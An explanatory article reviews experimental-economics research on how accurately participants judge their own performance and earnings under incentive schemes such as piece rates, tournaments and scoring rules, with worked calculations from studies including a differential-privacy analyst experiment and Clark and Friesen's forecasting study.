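# Perceived and realised earnings in incentivised experiments: how well people judge their own performance

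## What is compared when people estimate their own earnings?

An incentivised experiment is a study in which part of a participant's pay depends on their answers, choices or performance. Participants typically work on a task for about half an hour, in a university laboratory or online, and receive a fixed fee plus a bonus set by a rule the researchers explained at the start. Many of these experiments also ask participants how well they think they did. The researchers can check these opinions against a record of every answer and payment, whereas no such record exists for most opinions people hold about themselves, such as how well they drive.

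Perceived earnings, the bonus a participant believes they earned or will earn, are compared with realised earnings, the bonus they earned under the payment rule. The earnings gap is perceived earnings minus realised earnings, so someone who expects $8 and gets $6 has a gap of +$2. The gap does not measure how much better the person could have done, which some experiments assess separately. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024), a study of how analysts work with data that has noise added to protect privacy, compared participants' payoffs with those of a rational agent facing the same task. A participant can earn far less than the rational agent and still estimate their own bonus correctly.

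### How an experiment pays

Paying participants is almost compulsory in experimental economics. Gneezy (2026) notes in *Experimental methods* that the field's flagship journal considers only experiments with incentives, and that many economists believe payment makes people try harder and so perform better. Gneezy finds the field too rigid about this, partly because complicated payment schemes can confuse participants.

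The simplest pay scheme is a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit of output. Tournament pay depends on rank among participants. Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, used both with 80 people at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants sat in groups of four and added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. The piece rate paid 50 cents per correct sum. The tournament paid the best of the four $2 per correct sum and the other three nothing, so a person with a one-in-four chance of winning had the same expected pay under both schemes.

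The session had four tasks, and a random draw at the end decided which one counted towards pay. Experimenters often pay this way because, if every task counted, a participant could play safe in one to insure against a gamble in another, and each choice would be harder to interpret on its own.

A proper scoring rule pays people for reporting a belief, using a formula under which a person who maximises expected payment does best by reporting their true belief. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, used one with 82 students who took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. For each quiz, the students spread 100 percentage points over the possible scores from 0 to 10. Putting every point on the right score earned $2, putting every point on a wrong score earned nothing, and spreading the points over several scores earned an amount in between.

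That experiment combined rank-based pay, a scoring rule and a random draw. Each quiz paid $25 times the student's percentile rank among those who had already taken it, so someone who beat 60% of them earned $15. Students earned extra for their predictions. At the end, a random draw picked five of the 18 rounds, and each student received their average earnings from those five, which came to $20.23 for the typical student after about 90 minutes. To work out their pay in advance, a student would have needed to know their rank in five rounds they could not yet identify, plus the value of several probability forecasts. Moore and Healy asked students only about their scores, which is also more usual in research on overconfidence.

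### Why experimenters ask

Beliefs about performance help to explain choices. In Niederle and Vesterlund's third task, participants picked their own payment scheme. Men and women had solved about equally many sums, yet 73% of the men and only 35% of the women picked the tournament. Either a taste for competing or a belief about one's chances could produce that difference, so at the end of the session each participant guessed their rank, earning $1 per correct guess. Thirty of the 40 men and 17 of the 40 women guessed that they had come first. Controlling for these guesses reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament by about 27%.

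Some experimenters infer what people believe about their performance from a choice, rather than asking them. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reran one such experiment from 2005 online. Groups voted on whether a bonus should go to the better half on a knowledge test or be assigned by a lottery that gave each person an even chance. A vote for the test was meant to show that the voter expected to finish in the better half. But when Protte asked voters for their reasons, some who chose the test wanted control over the outcome, and others cited ideas about how bonuses ought to work. A choice is good evidence of a belief only if little else drives it, which is a fair argument for asking people directly.

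### Before the task, after it, and after feedback

The timing of the question matters too. Participants asked before the task have to guess both how hard it will be and how good they are at it, and a mistake about either can make their forecast wrong. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), an experiment on solving anagrams, players stated their chances of passing three levels of difficulty before, during and after a training stage. Before training, 14% were certain of passing the first level and one player was certain of failing it.

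After a task, people know what it involved but not what they got right. Moore and Healy compare this to a student who leaves a college entrance exam with a gut feeling about the result and waits days or weeks for the score. Once the score arrives, people know their own performance but are still unsure of other people's. Niederle and Vesterlund's participants saw a running count of their correct answers on the screen, so errors in their guesses about rank must have come mainly from their beliefs about the other three people in their group.

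### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" in ordinary speech covers several errors that need not occur together. Overestimation is believing one's own score or pay to be higher than it is. A runner overestimates her performance if she believes she finished a ten-kilometre race in 50 minutes but took 55. Overplacement is believing one did better relative to others than one did, as when she believes she finished in the first quarter of the field but came in the middle. Overprecision is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. She shows it if she is 90% sure of her time to within a minute after every race, but over a season the true time falls inside that range only half the time.

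Underestimation and underplacement are the same errors in the opposite direction. A person can overestimate and underplace herself at the same time. On a very hard course, for example, the runner may think she ran faster than she did and still wrongly believe that most of the field beat her.

Overplacement needs some care in the measuring, since some people really are better than others. Moore and Healy take the difference a person believes in and subtract the difference that exists:

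overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of the other person) − (own score − score of the other person)

A student who expects to score 8 against a rival's 5, but scores 8 against the rival's 7, has judged her own score perfectly. She has still overplaced herself by 2 points, because she expected a lead of 3 and had a lead of 1. Participants in Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment overplaced themselves on the whole, since 47 of them guessed that they had come first in their group when there were only twenty groups and, allowing for ties, about twenty first places.

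### One answer or the whole test

Experimenters can ask people for their item confidence, which is the probability that one particular answer is right, or for an overall estimate of their total score or pay on a whole task. Moore and Healy estimate that roughly 74% of overestimation studies rely on item confidence, and they think this is a problem. In their example, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give a probability from 50% to 100% that they chose correctly. Someone who is 95% sure but should be 70% sure overestimates their performance on that question and is also too certain. The two errors always occur together here, because being too sure that one of two options is wrong means being too sure that the other is right. They can occur separately when people estimate their total score on 20 questions, since a person can be far too sure of a score that is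 too low.

Item confidence, unlike an overall estimate, makes it possible to compare a person's confidence across their own answers. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 12 of 20 questions right. Ana says "60%" every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no resolution because she gives right and wrong answers the same rating. Ben says "90%" on each of his 12 right answers and "50%" on each of his 8 wrong ones. His resolution is excellent, but his average confidence is 74% against an accuracy of 60%. Ben's ratings are more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, while Ana's are more useful for predicting the total, because her probabilities add up to 12 and his add up to 14.8.

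### Errors about the score and errors about the rule

A participant who estimates a bonus has to turn a believed score into money, and may use the wrong rule to do it. Let x be the true score and b the score the participant believes they got. Let f be the true payment rule and g the rule as the participant understands it. Realised earnings are then f(x), perceived earnings are g(b), and the earnings gap splits into two parts:

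g(b) − f(x) = [f(b) − f(x)] + [g(b) − f(b)]

The difference f(b) − f(x) is the error from misjudging performance, calculated with the true payment rule. The difference g(b) − f(b) is the amount that misunderstanding the rule adds to or removes from the estimate, given the score the participant thinks they got.

The gap between perceived and realised earnings combines errors about performance with errors about the pay rate, and these can cancel out. For example, a participant answers 12 of 20 questions correctly at $0.50 each, but believes they got 15 right at $0.40 each. Realised pay is 12 × 0.50 = $6.00 and perceived pay is 15 × 0.40 = $6.00, so the gap is zero. Overestimating their performance raised their estimate by 7.50 − 6.00 = $1.50, and underestimating the rate lowered it by the same amount. An error about the rate can also look like overconfidence. A participant who knows they got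 12 right but thinks the rate is $0.60 will report $7.20, which is $1.20 too high, even though they judged their performance correctly.

Experimenters can separate the errors by asking participants for their believed score as well as their believed pay. They can then compute f(b) themselves, without asking how participants understood the rule. If participants are told their score and take it in, b equals x, so there is no error about performance and any remaining gap comes from the rule.

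The split involves a convention. Pricing the three imaginary answers at the mistaken rate of $0.40 would give errors of +$1.20 and −$1.20, with the same total, and the 30 cents of difference belongs to both mistakes jointly. Pricing at the true rate is more convenient because the experimenter always knows f. The formula also shows why an error about earnings need not be proportional to an error about the score. If a test pays $5 for 15 or more right answers and nothing below that, a person with 14 who believes they got 15 overestimates their earnings by $5, while a person with 3 who believes they got 12 estimates their earnings correctly.

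People misread payment rules, sometimes for months. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) studied warehouse workers whose bonus depended on their speed relative to a target. Working faster raised later targets. According to their model, a worker who understood the whole rule would slow down by at least 5.5%. Workers in the main field experiment slowed by 0.1%, which is not statistically different from zero. In a later online version with the same workforce, 19% mentioned the link to future targets when they described the best way to work, against 44% under a simplified scheme. Some of them had already worked under such incentives for up to ten months. The experiments measured effort, not estimates of pay, so they show that g can differ from f but not how large the resulting gap is.

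The wording of instructions alone can affect people's choices. Xue, Sitzia and Turocy (2017) repeated an experiment in which people chose among playing cards with simple cash values. In the original, an advance payment tied to one card had seemed to draw people away from the best one. The effect came back under the original instructions and disappeared when the instructions explained the payment more explicitly. But clearer explanations do not always prevent mistakes. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, gave participants clear information about the incentives in one popular scoring rule, over 40% of reports were wrong.

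Luck and other people's scores add noise to the comparison, even for participants who know their own performance exactly. From the scores in their experiment, Niederle and Vesterlund calculated the chance of winning the four-person tournament as under 2% with ten sums solved, about 27% with 13, about 48% with 14 and more than 70% with 15. A participant who solved 14 and knew these odds would expect around $13 from a tournament that pays either $28 or nothing. Estimated minus actual earnings would then be about −$15 or +$13, though the participant made no mistake. Across many such participants these gaps average out, so the average gap under tournament pay is more informative than any one person's. Paying by rank also means that a higher score does not always earn more. Moore and Healy's students averaged 8.86 out of ten on easy quizzes and 0.71 on hard ones, so two right answers on a hard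 quiz could earn more than eight on an easy one. The noise from drawing a paying round at random is easier to remove, because the experimenter can tell participants which round was drawn before asking what they think they earned.

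## What happens when participants are asked how much bonus they earned?

Experimenters who ask participants to judge their own performance usually ask for a score or a rank, but *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* asked for a sum of money. At the end of a one-hour session, 14 data analysts each estimated how much of a $30 bonus they had earned. They estimated $13.86 on average but had earned $18.17, an average gap (perceived minus realised) of −$4.31. Only four of the 14 earned less than they thought.

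The same analysts were too sure of their individual answers. On most questions they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number, but only about 68% of the ranges did. It is odd that they overrated their answers yet underestimated the money those answers earned, especially given the payment rules.

### What the analysts did

The analysts worked from charts that showed noisy counts with error bars. The noise protected the people in the data through a technique called differential privacy. The three data sets covered census records, hospital visits by people with diabetes, and students' ratings of their courses. The analysts answered four questions about a sample of 1,000 records from each data set. They could use six "remeasures" per data set, each of which made the estimates in one chart more precise.

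Three of the four questions asked for a count, such as how many people aged 65 or over were widowed or divorced. The fourth was a yes/no question, such as whether more than 327 people had never married and earned less than $100,000. Analysts answered it by splitting 100% between "yes" and "no". The researchers chose thresholds close to the true count, which made these questions hard. Analysts could earn up to $2.50 per question, on top of $25 for taking part.

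The analysts could consult a document explaining the scoring rules at any time, but the protocol had no step at which they learned the true counts. They answered questions about confidence and pay in an exit interview after the last data set.

### How an answer became money

The researchers published their formulas and constants. The worked payoffs that follow are calculations from those, not results from the paper.

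For yes/no questions they used the Brier score, also called the quadratic score, which adds up the squared errors of the two probabilities. Let q be the probability an analyst gave to the answer that turned out to be true. The error on each side is 1 − q, so the score is 2(1 − q)². Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The researchers subtracted the score from 2, divided by 2 and multiplied by $2.50, which comes to:

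pay = $2.50 × [1 − (1 − q)²]

A 50-50 split therefore earns $2.50 × 0.75, or about $1.88, whichever answer is right. Putting 80% on the right answer earns $2.40, putting 80% on the wrong one earns $0.90, and putting 100% on the wrong one earns nothing.

The analysts averaged $1.82 on these questions, slightly less than they would have made by always answering 50-50. Their median was much higher, at $2.39, so a minority of confident mistakes lowered the average. Over 70% of their answers put at least 80% on one side, but only a little over 60% favoured the correct side. Someone who always says 80% and is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 × $2.40 + 0.4 × $0.90 = $1.80, very close to what the analysts made. Always saying 60% would have earned that person $1.90.

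For counts the researchers used an interval score, which is a penalty:

penalty = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

If a range contains the truth, its penalty is just its width. The factor of 40 makes 95% ranges the best choice. Moving one end of a range outward by 1 always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 40 if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of the truth lying beyond that end is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A person who stops at that point on both sides has a range with a 95% chance of containing the truth.

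To turn the penalty into money, the researchers compared it with a constant C, which was different for each question:

pay = $2.50 × (C − penalty) / C, or nothing if the penalty is larger than C

They set C by simulating someone who always reported the displayed estimate plus or minus its displayed error, and choosing the penalty that only 5% of that person's answers would exceed. The constants run from 56.8 to 283.3. For a question about the length of hospital stays, C is 113.4, so a range 24 wide that contains the true value has a penalty of 24 and pays $2.50 × 89.4 / 113.4, or about $1.97. A range 13 wide that misses by 3 has a penalty of 13 + 120 = 133 and pays nothing. These widths are close to the averages, which were about 24 for all ranges and about 13 for those that missed.

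| Answer to a count question | C = 56.8 | C = 113.4 | C = 283.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 wide, holds the truth | $1.93 | $2.21 | $2.39 |
| 24 wide, holds the truth | $1.44 | $1.97 | $2.29 |
| 60 wide, holds the truth | $0 | $1.18 | $1.97 |
| 13 wide, misses by 1 | $0.17 | $1.33 | $2.03 |
| 13 wide, misses by 3 | $0 | $0 | $1.33 |

An analyst with no idea about a yes/no question can say so and collect 75% of the money, but one who has no idea about a count and gives a range from 25 to 975 gets nothing. Pay on a count question also depends on whether a range missed the answer by one person or by three, which nobody could tell from a noisy chart.

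### What their own answers implied about their pay

The 14 analysts gave 126 ranges, and about 40 of them did not contain the true value. If the ranges had been correct 95% of the time, about six would have missed. Two analysts never missed, and 11 gave ranges that contained the true value more than half the time.

The researchers connect this to earlier findings of overconfidence in experts' ranges, but the analysts may also have simply copied the range on the screen. When an analyst pointed at a bar, the tool displayed the estimate plus or minus its error, which was roughly one standard deviation. If the noise was close to normal, that range would contain the true value about 68% of the time. The requested 95% may also have meant little to the analysts. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen cite two studies in which changing the requested confidence level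 did not change people's ranges.

If the analysts understood the rules and believed their own answers, though, they should have expected a bonus of about $22. Ranges as wide as theirs would earn about $16 over the nine count questions if they contained the true value 95% of the time, and three yes/no answers held with 80% certainty would add about $6. The analysts earned about $4 less than $22 because they were too certain, and they guessed that they had earned about $4 less than they did.

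An analyst who understood the rules would have to be very pessimistic to estimate a bonus of $13.86. Even treating all three yes/no answers as coin tosses, the analyst would expect $5.63 from them, leaving $8.23 to come from the nine ranges. A range that held the truth paid about $1.89 on average, so the analyst would have to believe that fewer than five of the nine had held it, which isn't a sensible belief about ranges they are 95% sure of.

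On a scale from 0 to 100, the analysts rated their confidence in their answers at about 75 on average (median about 78). The researchers did not define the scale as a probability. If the analysts meant that 75% of their answers were right, they were a little too optimistic, since about two thirds of their answers either included the true count or leaned in the right direction. Just afterwards, they estimated their earnings at 46% of the maximum.

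### Why the estimates might have been too low

An obvious possible explanation for the analysts' errors about their pay is that they misunderstood the scoring rules. The researchers warn that they cannot separate money lost through misunderstanding the rules from money lost for other reasons. Their warning is about why the analysts earned less than an ideal rational agent would have, but the same problem affects the analysts' estimates of their pay. The exit interview asked generally how well the analysts thought they had done, but not how many of their ranges they thought contained the true value, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from misunderstanding the rules and how much from misjudging performance.

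Some misreadings would produce guesses that are too low. People used to school tests might assume that a 50-50 answer earns half marks, or $1.25. That would give $3.75 for the three yes/no questions, on which the analysts actually earned about $5.46. The difference would account for $1.71 of the $4.31 gap, which is close to an upper limit because most of their yes/no answers were nowhere near 50-50. The rest must come mainly from the count questions, where an analyst who remembered the 40-fold penalty but not how much a decent range earned could easily guess too low.

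The task may have encouraged low guesses. Every chart had error bars, the yes/no thresholds were close to the true counts, and the analysts had little experience with this kind of data, rating their familiarity with differential privacy at 2.2 out of 5. They also could not expect to earn the full $30, since even a rational agent with far more remeasures would average only about $9.10 out of $10 on each data set.

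The interview setting may also have influenced the answers. The first author ran the sessions online, and the researchers had recruited partly through their own networks, so participants may have answered modestly to avoid the embarrassment of seeming boastful. The data provide no test of this explanation.

People's estimates of their bonus may also reflect their general outlook, as well as how well they think they answered. *Optimism and Overconfidence* (2016), a laboratory experiment, treats optimism and overconfidence as separate traits and finds that both are needed to explain people's beliefs about their own performance when it affects their pay. Optimistic people also tended to be overconfident. A pessimist could therefore have a fair view of their answers and still name a low sum. Another, more general reason for the mismatch is that people's confidence in single answers often differs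 from their estimate of the total, even when no money is involved.

### How far to trust the result

The study was small and exploratory, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmatory evidence. Of the 14 participants, four guessed too high and up to ten guessed too low. If both errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as four to ten would occur in about 18% of such samples, so the imbalance could be due to chance. The researchers published the average gap but not its spread, so a few very low guesses could account for much of the gap.

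The estimate also rests on a single exit interview question. The analysts earned nothing for getting it right, so they may have given it only a few seconds' thought. The study had two smaller problems. Two of the 14 analysts came from early sessions in which the researchers described the error bars wrongly, but the researchers kept them because a follow-up suggested that the mistake had not affected their answers. A software bug swapped the labels in two questions, which the researchers scored against the data the analysts had actually seen.

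These weaknesses matter more for the gap in pay than for the narrow ranges, because the pay estimates are 14 unpaid guesses. The finding about ranges rests on 126 answers with money attached to each, and it matches much earlier research.

### Experiments that ask for something close to pay

Other studies that ask for the bonus itself are hard to find, partly because participants often cannot work it out. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, each guess determines the chance of winning an 80-token prize. The instructions include the sentence "You don't need to understand the payment rules" and a button for anyone curious about them. Even a participant who clicked it would learn only a probability, because each round pays either 5 or 85 tokens when the fixed part is 5.

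Some researchers choose simpler payment rules, though usually to get honest answers, not to help people follow their earnings. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes a method that pays participants if their guess falls within a small interval around the correct value, which makes it easy for them to see that answering honestly is in their interest. But the experiment asked each person for 88 probability reports, so adding up their likely pay would still have been hard.

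The bonus can also depend on events after the participant has left. Protte paid a £5 bonus based on a group vote and the median score of 100 people, and announced the result once all 100 had finished. Protte asked participants about their scores instead of the bonus. Their errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the analysts', with 55.5% overestimating their score and 33.5% underestimating it.

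*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) offers indirect evidence that people can think a bonus is harder to earn than it is. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked for spelling mistakes in an article for a base payment of $0.50. Some could earn an extra $1 by finding at least 5 mistakes, and others by finding at least 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. Each article contained 20 planted mistakes, so 25% was at most 5. The two targets were nearly the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more mistakes on average. The researchers suggest that these workers, who did not know how many mistakes there were, may have thought they needed more than 5. If so, some would have earned the bonus while believing they had missed it. However, the researchers did not ask workers whether they thought they had earned it, and a percentage target might simply make people try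 harder.

In gambling research, participants tend to err in the other direction. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes an experiment in which people played a slot machine game and could win real money. They overestimated how many times they had won, and more so when the machine played winning sounds after spins that paid back less than the bet. They were estimating the number of wins, not the amount of money, but someone who worked out their winnings from the wins they remembered would err in the same direction.

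Investors seem to make a similar mistake. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* reports an experiment in which people judged their investment ability by the gains and losses they had locked in by selling, and neglected how their whole portfolio performed. The analysts would instead underestimate their earnings if they counted only the answers they felt sure of, because the scoring rules also paid for half-sure answers and narrow misses.

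Laboratory markets come closest to testing whether the analysts' combination of errors is common. In *Simultaneous over- and underconfidence*, Maciejovsky and Kirchler ran six markets with 12 traders each. The traders' ranges were generally too narrow. When the researchers compared traders' certainty about their predictions with the predictions' accuracy, they found overconfidence in some periods, underconfidence in others, and a good match in others.

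Wang and colleagues had 112 students trade an asset worth either 300 or 100 points in groups of eight, over 14 paid periods. Before trading, each student received a private clue about the asset's value, stated how likely the higher value was, and guessed how their profit for that period would rank in the group. Students earned money for accurate answers. Among students new to the experiment, being too certain given the clue was almost unrelated to expecting too high a rank, with a correlation of 0.05. Two measures of excess certainty, one based on probabilities and one on the price students put on the asset, correlated at 0.52. The students were forecasting their rank, not estimating money they had already earned, but the results make it less surprising that the analysts were too sure of their ranges and too pessimistic about their pay.

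After trading, the students guessed their rank again with the full list of prices in front of them. In several versions of the market, their second guesses were closer to the truth, but they were about as overconfident or underconfident as before.

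## Do people overestimate or underestimate how they do at paid tasks?

The 14 analysts underestimated their pay, contrary to one of the best-known findings in psychology, that people are too optimistic about their own prospects. In surveys since 1980, most people have said they are more likely than their peers to get a high starting salary and stay married, and less likely to lose their job or have a car accident. But these surveys typically paid nothing for careful answers and did not check what later happened to each person. Surveys that did follow up on people's incomes had mixed results. Clark and Friesen (2003), in *Rational Expectations of Own Performance*, describe one in which Americans were too optimistic about changes in their income, and another in which Dutch heads of household were generally too pessimistic. In their own experiment, they could check every forecast within 90 minutes.

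### Forecasting wins on two new tasks

The participants were 239 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who came in groups of 12 and earned NZ$23.97 on average. Both tasks were new to them. In one, they moved a cursor around a spreadsheet to find the highest value of a hidden function. A cell showed its number only when the cursor was on it, and the highest value moved to a new place each round. The other task was to crack a code in which each letter of a five-letter word stood for another letter. The code changed every round, so participants could get better at the method but couldn't reuse an answer.

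Each round lasted 60 seconds. Everyone played two sets of ten rounds on one task and then two sets on the other, with decoding first in half of the sessions. After two practice rounds, participants forecast how many of the first ten rounds they would win, and how many of the second ten. They learned after each round whether they had won. After the first set, they saw their forecast for the second and could change it.

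In eight sessions, participants won by meeting a fixed standard: reaching 100,000 on a hill whose top was 100,400, or decoding two words. In the other 12 sessions, the best five of the 12 people won each round, so participants necessarily won an average of about 4.17 rounds out of ten.

Each win earned 2 points. Every point added one percentage point to the chance of getting NZ$30 instead of NZ$8 in a final draw, so a win was worth about 44 cents on average. In 16 of the 20 sessions, participants also earned points for each set's forecast:

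points = 5 − (forecast − wins)² / 20

An exact forecast earned 5 points, and a forecast that was wrong by all ten rounds earned nothing. Under a rule like this, people might forecast low and then lose on purpose to make the forecast accurate. Clark and Friesen removed this incentive by awarding 2 points for each win, since one more win never lowered the forecast payment by more than 0.95 points.

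### Too low against a fixed standard, about right by rank

For each task, participants made one forecast for the first set and two for the second, an early one and a revised one. Clark and Friesen analysed the two task orders separately, which gives 12 average forecasts for each way of winning. When winning depended on a fixed standard, six of the 12 were too low, one was too high, and five had no statistically significant error.

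The biggest errors were in decoding. Participants who did the decoding second won 3.42 of their first ten rounds on average and forecast 3.58 wins for the next ten, but they won 5.27. They would have underestimated what they earned from winning in those later rounds by about 74 cents.

| Task (fixed standard) | Wins in first ten rounds | Revised forecast for next ten | Wins in next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
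| Decoding, done second | 3.42 | 3.58 | 5.27 |
| Decoding, done first | 3.07 | 3.67 | 4.83 |
| Hill search, done second | 2.74 | 3.80 | 4.59 |
| Hill search, done first | 3.19 | 4.33 | 3.96 |

Forecasts were too low in the three cases where people improved by more than 1.7 rounds. In the fourth case, people improved by less than one round and their forecast was slightly but not significantly too high. Participants seem to have judged their current performance fairly well but poorly judged how fast they were learning. Clark and Friesen similarly speculate that decoding left more room to improve because it rewarded keyboard skill and each letter solved early in a round helped with later ones. Even after ten rounds of experience, the revised decoding forecasts for the second set were further off than those for the first set, in both task orders.

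Forecasts were much better when winning depended on rank. Eight of the 12 average forecasts had no significant error, three were too high and one was too low. All three overestimates came from the hill search when it was the first task, where participants expected to win about half a round more than they did. The evidence for these four errors is also weaker, since only one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with all seven errors under the fixed standard.

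Clark and Friesen had expected rank to be harder to forecast, because it depends on other people's ability as well as one's own. They later concluded that the two forecasts need different information. Participants got some idea from the practice rounds of where they stood in the group, but against a fixed standard they probably learned only that they were not good enough yet. Improvement with practice also affects the two forecasts differently. If everyone gets faster at the same rate, the best five of 12 still win each round and nobody's expected number of wins changes. People who ignore their own learning will therefore make no error on average under rank, but will forecast too low against a fixed standard.

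The counts of six, one and eight out of 12 come from the 2003 working paper and are not independent tests, because the same people made three forecasts for each task. The version published in the *Economic Journal* has the same overall result. Clark and Friesen (2009), in *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance*, report that zero average error or underconfidence was far more common than overconfidence, and that underconfidence was greatest in forecasts against a fixed standard. It was also greatest among people who tried harder or used better methods.

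### An average of zero can hide large errors

A group's average error can be zero even when everyone in it misjudges their own performance. If half the group expects seven wins, the other half expects one, and everyone gets four, the errors cancel out, but each person is wrong by three wins, or about $1.32 at 44 cents per win.

The rank-based sessions had a similar result. For three of the four revised forecasts, the average error was not significantly different from zero. Clark and Friesen plotted each person's forecast and found roughly as many too high as too low. Some people were wrong by as many as six rounds out of ten, even in the second set of their second task. In the fourth case, the hill search when it was done first, the average forecast was too high, but only 42% of participants had forecast too many wins, while 32% had forecast too few and 26% were exactly right.

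In the decoding forecasts against a fixed standard, by contrast, most people were wrong in the same direction. The revised forecast was too low for 57% of participants when decoding came first and for 71% when it came second.

### Paying for the forecasts changed nothing

Four of the rank-based sessions paid only for winning, not for accurate forecasts. Clark and Friesen compared the 48 people in these sessions with 96 people who did the same tasks but were also paid for accuracy. The paid forecasts were no closer to the truth on average and no less spread out. People paid for accuracy didn't try less hard at the tasks, so there was no sign that anyone lost on purpose. Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, note that the 2009 article also found little or no effect of paying for forecasts.

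The payment may have been too small to improve forecasts. Being wrong by one round cost 0.05 points, or about one cent, and being wrong by three cost about ten cents. Clark and Friesen acknowledge that a larger reward might improve forecasts, but it might also tempt people to lose on purpose. They also ran the comparison only under rank, where forecasts were already nearly unbiased, so we can't tell whether payment would have corrected the low forecasts in the decoding task.

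### Quizzes that point the same way, mostly

Several later experiments inferred people's confidence from whether they would bet on their own quiz answers. Blavatskyy (2008), in *Betting on own knowledge*, asked 48 students in Zurich ten general knowledge questions. They then chose between being paid if a randomly picked answer was right and taking a lottery with a stated chance of winning. They were not told that this chance equalled the share of questions they had answered correctly. Thirty-one students (65%) preferred the lottery, which Blavatskyy counts as underconfidence, 14 (29%) preferred to bet on their answers, and three (6%) said they had no preference.

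These percentages show the direction of people's errors but not their size. A student who was nearly right about their score still had to choose between the options or declare them equal. Urbig, Stauf and Weitzel (2009) argue in *What is your level of overconfidence?* that, for this kind of reason, the method classifies too few people as accurate. Their own bets allowed for different levels of confidence. Murad and colleagues report that the average confidence they measured over ten quiz questions was extremely close to the actual success rate, so people were accurate on average rather than underconfident.

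Murad and colleagues asked 86 people in Nottingham which of two cities had the larger population, paying £0.50 for each right answer. Forty of them also chose between a bet that each answer was right and various guaranteed sums. Their choices implied confidence about 21 percentage points below their success rate. The gap fell to 8.6 points once the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes to risk, since a cautious person may refuse a bet they expect to win. The other 46 just stated their confidence, which was 2.7 points below their success rate, a gap not significantly different from zero.

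Part of the underconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers dropped four questions that fewer than 40% of people got right, because they thought these might be misleading. People could not state a confidence below 50%, so their average confidence on those questions had to be too high. Leaving the questions out moves the overall average towards underconfidence.

### Taking too much credit for a team's work

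People overestimated themselves in a large experiment on teamwork. Kinnl, Möller and Walter (2023), in *Borrowed Plumes*, recruited 2,747 people online and paired them at random to solve a sliding puzzle, taking turns to move one tile. A good move reduced the number of moves still needed and a bad one increased it. A person's share of the work was:

share = (own good moves − own bad moves) / (team's good moves − team's bad moves) × 100

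Participants learned this formula beforehand but couldn't easily keep count while playing. After each puzzle they stated their own share as a percentage, without feedback. One group had a better chance of a bonus the more accurate their answers were. That group claimed 55% on average, 6.13 percentage points more than they had contributed. Since two partners' shares of a solved puzzle add up to 100%, two typical partners would together have claimed about 111%.

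The overestimates came mainly from people who had done less than half of the work. Among everyone paid for accuracy, someone who had contributed ten points more claimed only about 1.3 points more. Most people seem to have started from a guess of a little over half and stayed near it, so those who had done little claimed too much.

Men and women overestimated their share equally. In a second group, people received a larger bonus for claiming a larger share. Their claims were about 11 points higher than the honest group's, so claimed shares are poor evidence of what people believe when a higher claim earns more money. In a third group, a higher claim took money from the partner, and claims were only about 3 points higher than the honest group's.

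The 6-point figure covers only solved puzzles, about 70% of the total, so it describes how people divide credit for a success. The incentive for accuracy was also weak, because a claim wrong by 20 points reduced the chance of a 50p prize only from 100% to 92%.

### Which differences go with which direction

The studies differ in several ways at once, including the task, the timing of the question and the standard people judged themselves against.

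| Study | Task | When people estimated | Judged against | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Friesen | Code and hill search, both new | Before each set | Fixed standard | Too low or none |
| Clark and Friesen | The same tasks | Before each set | Best 5 of 12 | Mostly none |
| *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* | Reading noisy charts | Afterwards | Own bonus | Too low |
| Blavatskyy | General knowledge | Afterwards | Own score | Too low |
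| Urbig and colleagues | Quiz | Afterwards | Own score | None |
| Murad and colleagues | City populations | With each answer | That answer | Too low or none |
| Protte | Knowledge test | Afterwards | Own score | Too high |
| Kinnl and colleagues | Puzzle with a partner | Afterwards | Share of the work | Too high |

Whether people are asked before or after the task does not determine if they overestimate or underestimate how they do, since estimates made afterwards were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The timing does matter for the cause of the error, because only people who are forecasting can fail to foresee how much they will improve.

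The standard matters more, and the evidence for this is better because Clark and Friesen changed only the definition of a win, keeping the tasks and the pay for winning the same. Most other studies that used an absolute measure, such as a score or a bonus, also found estimates that were too low or about right, with the exception of Protte's knowledge test.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate how they compare with others depends on how high the bar is. In Urbig and colleagues' experiment, more than 95% of participants believed they had beaten the bottom quarter, about half believed they had beaten the median, and only 7% believed they had beaten three quarters of people. The true figures would be about 75%, 50% and 25%, so the group was overconfident about the low bar and underconfident about the high one. In Clark and Friesen's experiment, the best five of 12 won, a bar close to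 the middle, which may be one reason why their participants were about right.

People seem to overestimate how well they do at familiar tasks. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, paid poker and chess players for accurate forecasts of how they would rank. Both groups forecast too high, although the chess players' forecasts were informed guesses and the poker players' were close to random. Familiarity may not be the only reason, since the players had chosen to enter a tournament and people who expect to do badly may stay away.

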